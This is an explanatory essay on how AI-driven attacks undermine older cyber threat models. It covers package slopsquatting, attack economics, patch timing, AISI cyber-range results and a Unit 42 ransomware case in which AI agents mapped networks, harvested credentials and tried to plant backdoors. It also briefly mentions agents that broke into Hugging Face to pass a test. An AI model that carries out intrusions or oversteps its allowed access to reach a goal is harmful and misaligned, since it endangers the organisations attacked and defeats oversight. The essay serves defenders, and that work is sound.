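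In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) looked up four package names that a recent paper had given as examples of names invented by models, and found all four on PyPI. One of them, tabula, formats text tables and was last updated in 2012. A developer who wants to extract tables from a PDF needs tabula-py. This mistake involves no attacker, but checking that the package exists doesn't catch it either.

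A package's history is more informative. A developer can check its age, publisher and source code, and be suspicious of one that appeared last week. These checks would have exposed many typosquats and should expose many slopsquats. Download counts are less reliable, as Lanyado's empty package shows. The checks also help only if the developer makes them, and Eriksen admits that when npm's tool asks whether to install an unfamiliar package, "I would've just hit y." An agent may install the package without asking anyone.

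Root.cz reports that the npm registry rejects new names too similar to existing ones, a rule designed for typing errors. npm also lets an organisation own a prefix such as `@ember/`, so that nobody else can publish a package under a misspelt or invented name that begins with it. When Churilov disclosed an earlier list of shared names, the security company Socket judged that outsiders could register 12 of the 18 npm names, and PyPI's security team found that 41 of more than 100 Python names could still be registered under its rules. The registries could reserve these names with little effort, as they could reserve common misspellings, but models invent far too many others to list in advance.

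Model developers can reduce how often models invent package names. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, looking up relevant packages before answering cut the rate for Python from 24.7 to 11.5 per cent. Spracklen and colleagues retrained one model on answers without invented names, which cut its rate from 16.1 to 2.7 per cent but also lowered its score on a coding test from 51.4 to 25.3 per cent. *PackMonitor* (2026) is designed to eliminate invented names by monitoring the model as it writes. Any method that takes its list of valid names directly from a public registry has the same weakness as the existence check, because an attacker can add a name to that list.

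An approved list kept by the company avoids this weakness. Developers and agents may install only packages that somebody has examined, so a wrong name fails whether a person mistyped it or a model invented it. Spracklen and colleagues call lists of known good packages "blunt and reactive" because they need constant updating. This upkeep is a real drawback. The protection also depends on how carefully reviewers examine each package, because approving anything found on PyPI only repeats the existence check.

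The table compares these remedies. The judgements follow from the arguments above and are not measured success rates.

| Remedy | Misspelt name | Invented name | Hijacked genuine package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that the package exists | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Check its age and publisher | Often works | Often works | Fails |
| Flag names close to popular ones | Usually works | Usually fails | Fails |
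| Prefixes with an owner | Works after the prefix | Works after the prefix | Fails |
| Approved list | Works | Works | Works if it fixes the version |

The last column matters because a correct name can also lead to malware. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that on 17 November 2026 an attacker published two versions of Microsoft's genuine agent-framework package that stole passwords and access tokens. The package had about 192,000 downloads a month and a respectable history. A company that allowed only the previous version, 1.26.0, would have been safe.

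Eric Paulsen of Coder, which sells development environments, told Help Net Security that teams should install packages from an internal copy of approved versions. In case a reviewer approves a bad package by mistake, he would also delete each build environment after use, use short-lived credentials and limit outgoing connections. NVIDIA gives similar advice about credentials and connections for agents.

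## Patching and detection timed to human attackers

A company that installs only approved package versions has to approve security fixes too. When a publisher releases a patch, a new version that corrects a flaw, the company stays exposed until someone reviews and installs it. How long that can safely take depends on how fast attackers work.

Many organisations plan as if skilled attackers were few, slow and expensive. If they are, defenders have days to install a patch and hours to respond to an alarm, and a small company can expect no expert to attack it. Suppose the payments office therefore installs patches once a month and reads its security alerts at 9 a.m. each day.

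### A prize of £200

Most internet users seem to come to no harm in any given year, although many neglect basic security. Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) tries to explain why. It argues that an attacker who goes after a million people at once faces their defences taken together, so his method has to be profitable on average. He can't look for each person's weakest point, as he could with a single chosen victim. There are therefore far fewer victims than there would be if one gap in a person's defences were enough, even though nearly everyone has a gap. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts are worth.

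An attack is worth making if the chance of success multiplied by the gain is greater than the cost of an attempt. Suppose that breaking into a small office is worth £200 to a thief and works once in 100 attempts, so each attempt brings in £2 on average. If an attempt takes £5 of human time, the thief loses an average of £3 each time and leaves small offices alone. If software can make the attempt for £0.50, he makes an average profit of £1.50 each time, even though the offices' defences haven't changed.

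The break-even success rate is c/G. At £5 an attempt, attacking the office is unprofitable if fewer than 2.5 per cent of attempts succeed. If the cost falls tenfold to £0.50, the office has to keep the success rate below a tenth of that threshold, or 0.25 per cent. The office could also reduce G, for example by capping the transfers that one stolen login can make.

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* separates attacks whose cost hardly depends on the number of victims from attacks that need work on each one. The second kind reaches far fewer people, so the attacker has to identify and choose victims who are worth more than average. An AI agent that studies each victim without human help, as the spear-phishing tool did, replaces that work with a much smaller computing cost.

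AI may also reduce the cost of preparing an attack. Vauda's *Failure got cheap* describes a simple model by Carlini and colleagues in which an attack is worth the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and writing a program to exploit it. If each victim brings in £10 and the preparation costs £20,000, the attacker needs 2,000 victims to break even. If AI cuts that cost to £200, 20 victims are enough, and software that only a few dozen companies use becomes worth attacking.

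This economic account applies only to thieves. A government's spies can spend more on an attack than the stolen files would sell for, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to pass a test. Even for thieves, some costs may not fall much, such as the cost of moving stolen money without being traced. A criminal attack still has to be profitable, as it did in 2011. The office's safety depended on how much an attempt cost, which its threat model probably didn't include.

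### From 63 days to minus seven

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigates break-ins and publishes yearly findings. One of them is the mean time to exploit, which compares the date when attackers first use a flaw with the date of the patch. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives these figures:

| Year | Mean time to exploit |
|---|---|
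| 2018 | 63 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

A negative number means that attacks began, on average, before a patch existed. The latest figure comes from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026).

In 2018, an office that installed patches monthly would usually have fixed the average flaw before attackers exploited it. By 2024, monthly patching was usually too slow, and AI agents can hardly be the reason. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the best models of early 2024 could barely complete beginners' hacking tasks. No model completed an expert-level task before April 2025.

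The assumption that defenders have weeks to install a patch therefore gets the label "never valid", though analysts seem to have been right to make it in 2018. "Became incorrect over time", a phrase from the Flight Safety Foundation's slides, describes its history better. An analyst who had rechecked the assumption in 2024 would have found the problem without considering AI.

The mean can mislead because a few very early attacks pull it down. Suppose attackers use two flaws 59 days before the patch and eight flaws six days after it. The mean is (−118 + 48)/10, or −7 days, yet a quick defender could have patched eight of the ten flaws in time. A defender who patches monthly would be in time for only one or two of those eight, since a patch has about a one in five chance of arriving within six days of the next monthly update.

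The series also counts only exploited flaws. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic*, from another security vendor, reports that 0.8 per cent of the disclosures it counted in 2025 were confirmed as exploited, up from less than 0.1 per cent in 2022. Most patches are still not urgent, although it is hard to know in advance which are urgent.

According to Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026), a summary of Mandiant's findings, the median time that an intruder spent inside a network rose from 11 to 14 days. Mandiant (2026) links the increase to spies and insiders who prioritize stealth and long-term access. Being able to respond within hours helps defenders little if they take two weeks to notice an intruder.

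Other intruders work quickly. Unit 42, the investigations team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reviewed more than 750 incidents from 2025. BusinessWorld's *AI-driven cyberattacks now breach systems in 72 minutes, study finds* reports that the time attackers took to steal data had fallen to 72 minutes, from 285 minutes the year before. Unit 42 attributes the change to AI, but the figures compare two years, not attackers with and without AI, and Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such attacks. Even at the 2024 speed, an intruder who broke into the payments office at 8 p.m. would have stolen data by 1 a.m., so reading the alerts at nine the next morning was already too late to stop the theft.

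### Thirty-two steps to take over a network

AISI builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, to measure how far a model can carry an attack by itself. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* describes it as four connected networks with about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

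Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in April 2026. It completed 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then completed 2 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that GPT-5.5 completed 3 of 10 and a newer version of Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10.

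With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent for a result of 3 in 10, and from 26 to 88 per cent for 6 in 10, so the improvement between the two versions could be luck. However, the newer version also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

The range is easier to attack than a real company's network. The model starts with network access, nobody is watching for intruders, there is little defensive software, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

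AISI's shorter tests show how quickly such results go out of date. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of hacking task that leading models complete 80 per cent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a rate of nearly sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above that trend, but AISI could not tell how far above because its longest tasks were too easy for them.

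### A hardened network for $168

AISI next built a harder range, "Zero Energy", with help from the security company SpecterOps. The NCSC, the British cyber security agency, reviewed it. The range simulates a company that does sensitive research. The company's computers run software that blocks suspicious programs, administrators work from a dedicated machine, and internal traffic is signed or encrypted. Unlike in The Last Ones, the designers planted no attack route. The goal was to start without any login and obtain the scrambled password of the research systems' main administrator.

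*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Engadget) reports that AISI spent five months on the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. The times and costs come from *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026).

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
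| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every time | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The $168 cost is more striking than the exact rate, because it would buy less than two hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour. A thief who paid that much for each attempt and succeeded once in 100 would have to gain more than $16,800 from that success to make a profit. That rules out attacking an office worth £200, but probably not a medium-sized company.

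The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that make public versions refuse such requests. Nobody responded to the intrusion, the software lacked recent patches, and a Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off for technical reasons. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into machines on the network's edge, so they may have skipped the hardest part of the defence. But AISI thinks larger budgets, better tools or a human helper could improve the models' results.

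Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks without help, given the practices the NCSC commonly finds.

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so a team that noticed each intrusion in the first hour and shut it down within the next three hours would have stopped all 12 runs. But the payments office reads its alerts only once a day. If a run of median length started at 6 p.m., it would finish at about 9:24 the next morning, 24 minutes after someone opened the first alert.

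It is less clear whether skilled attackers are still few. Criminals cannot simply buy Astra without its safeguards, but they can download open-weight models, whose files anyone may run and alter. Haigh expects some of these to match Astra at hacking during 2027, based on AISI's estimate that they trail by four to six months. The Decoder reports that the gap is wider on the cyber ranges than on short tasks, which makes his date uncertain. An office that relies on a shortage of capable attackers should at least treat that assumption as "not established" and check it again soon.

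### Two weeks of work in under ten hours

Laboratory tests cannot show what criminals do. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a real ransomware case, in which a criminal breaks into a company and demands money. A person chose the goals and made the important decisions, and AI agents did most of the work:

1. The attacker entered through a programming interface that was open to the internet, and an agent mapped the company's internal services.
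2. Agents searched the company's code for passwords and access tokens that employees had left in it.
3. With those tokens, the attacker got into the system that stored the company's secrets and took administrator credentials.
4. The attacker misused the company's automatic software-building system to steal keys to its cloud accounts, and tried to plant backdoors in the files that configure them.
5. The stolen keys gave the attacker the use of the company's own AI models, at the company's expense.

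The intrusion took less than ten hours and used more than 50 known techniques. Unit 42 estimates that several teams of human testers would have needed about two weeks. Unit 42 found no previously unknown flaw and no exceptional skill in the attack. The agents left the victim an 80-page report on its weaknesses.

The two weeks are Unit 42's estimate, not a measurement, and its article ends by advertising a service against AI-driven attacks. Some of the evidence that AI was involved is a statement the attacker made during negotiations, who may have exaggerated to frighten the victim into paying. Unit 42 also found traces of AI use, such as structured notes that agents passed to one another and scripts that appeared machine-written. The ratio is vague because two weeks could mean 336 hours of elapsed time, which is 34 times as long as the attack, or 80 working hours for one person.

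CyberScoop quotes Unit 42's Rubin as saying that defences built up over years "weren't necessarily built for or prepared for these machine-speed attacks". For example, suppose a company takes 24 hours to act on an alert raised at the start of an intrusion. In a two-week intrusion, it still has 13 days to limit the damage, but in a ten-hour intrusion, it acts 14 hours after the end. To act at the same relative point in the shorter intrusion, it would have to respond within 24 × 10/336 hours, or about 43 minutes.

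If Unit 42's estimate is even roughly right, the assumption that a thorough intrusion takes a skilled team many days is "no longer valid". However, one case does not show how many criminals can do the same.

### The stages of an attack and the time each one takes

The same case is also the best argument that older threat models still describe attacks correctly. Like human intruders, the agents had to find a way in, collect credentials, gain wider access and reach something valuable. Each stage gave the company a chance to stop them. A rule that protects important code from unreviewed changes stopped them from planting backdoors, and it would have worked however fast the agents acted.

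Suppose an attack has five stages and the attacker gets through each one 80 per cent of the time. About 33 per cent of attacks (0.8⁵) then succeed. A control that cuts the chance of passing one stage from 80 to 20 per cent reduces this to about 8 per cent, whether the attack takes two weeks or ten hours. But a control that works only if a person reacts loses its value when the attack ends before that person can act. Analysts can therefore keep the list of stages, but they have to reassess every control that relies on the attack being slow.

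Easily repeated attempts weaken the blocking controls somewhat, as they do with prompt injection. If 8 per cent of attacks succeed, a criminal who makes 20 independent attempts has about an 81 per cent chance of getting in at least once. That figure overstates the risk for a company with a sound control but is about right for one with many different small gaps.

The routes into companies are familiar too. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* summarises the NCSC's report on the year to August 2026. Among large organisations, 88 per cent of incidents began in one of four ways: a flaw in a public application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or a flaw in a remote-access service. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, blames years of neglected maintenance and missing basic protections, which AI has exposed. Haigh admits that nothing in his own advice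 after Zero Energy is new except the urgency. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* lists that advice, which includes taking systems off the internet if they don't need to be on it, using passkeys, protecting administrators' accounts and testing backups.

The fact that most attacks fail is less reassuring than it used to be. Seven of Mythos Preview's first ten attempts on The Last Ones failed, even though nobody was defending the network. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every attempt on a much harder network.

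### Defenders who use the same models

Defenders can use AI to find flaws before attackers do. AISI spent two weeks using several leading models to look for faults in a test copy of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real ones. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* says Mythos has already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. GC3's *When AI leaves the lab*, a British government case study on using such models in defence, cautions that a model with a high benchmark score will not necessarily do as well on real systems. The same caution applies to attackers' models.

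It is not obvious whether attackers or defenders gain more. A software company that finds a flaw first can protect all its customers with one patch, while an attacker has to break into them one by one. But the patch protects only the customers who install it, and it shows everyone else where the flaw was. Unit 42's *Incident Response Report* (2026) says that attackers have automated comparing new software with old to find what changed, and that they start scanning for a new flaw within 15 minutes of its announcement. The more flaws defenders find, the more patches customers have to install quickly, and the NCSC's *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'* (2026) tells organisations to get ready for this.

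AI therefore helps defenders most when they control the software and can fix it immediately, as AISI could. A payments office that buys its software ends up with more patches waiting to be installed.

### Three days to patch

Governments have started to shorten their deadlines. On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026), the American cyber defence agency, issued a directive to civilian federal agencies that combines and revises two earlier ones. Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on 'highest risk' vulnerabilities* (2026) explains how it sets priorities. An agency asks four questions about each flaw:

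- Is the affected system connected to the internet?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list of those that attackers are known to have used?
- Can an attacker automate the exploit?
- Does the exploit give partial or total control?

If the flaw meets at least three of these criteria, the agency has three days to fix it. Deadlines previously averaged two to three weeks. In one agency that CISA examined, 1 per cent of flaws fell under the three-day rule, and more than 60 per cent could wait for the next regular update. TechTarget's *What CISA's new remediation directive means for CISOs* reports that CISA official Chris Butera named AI as the main reason for the change.

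Agencies had until 7 December 2026, a period of 180 days, to begin. FedRAMP (2026), which approves cloud services for federal use, made matching rules compulsory for its providers from the same date.

Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, doubts that more than 100 agencies can meet a three-day deadline. Butera replies that CISA chose three days over 24 hours because agencies should be able to meet that deadline. After Zero Energy, Haigh advised British organisations to patch within hours. Smaller organisations will probably find either target difficult, as an analyst told TechTarget.

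Patching every flaw on time would still leave a gap, because the deadline starts only when a patch exists. In the example with ten flaws, a three-day deadline protects against the eight that attackers used six days after the patch, but not against the two they used 59 days before it. The directive partly allows for this. *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026) reports that an agency may also disable the vulnerable system or take it off the internet. CISA adds that a patch generally does not remove an attacker who is already inside, so agencies have to check for one (quoted in *With AI threats, CISA offers agencies guidelines for patching software vulnerabilities*, ABA Banking Journal, 2026).

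In Unit 42's case, the agents had set up overlapping ways back in through login keys, cloud accounts and the software-building system, so closing one would not have removed the attacker. Unit 42 recommends preparing software that cancels credentials, ends sessions and isolates accounts all at once. A false alarm can make such software cut off honest employees, so the payments office should decide in advance which systems it can do without for an hour.

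Haigh advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. The office can start with two assumptions in its own analysis, that it installs patches once a month and checks alerts at nine. It may not be able to afford someone to watch alerts all night, but it can still take the invoice server off the public internet. This protects the server before a patch exists and while staff are asleep.
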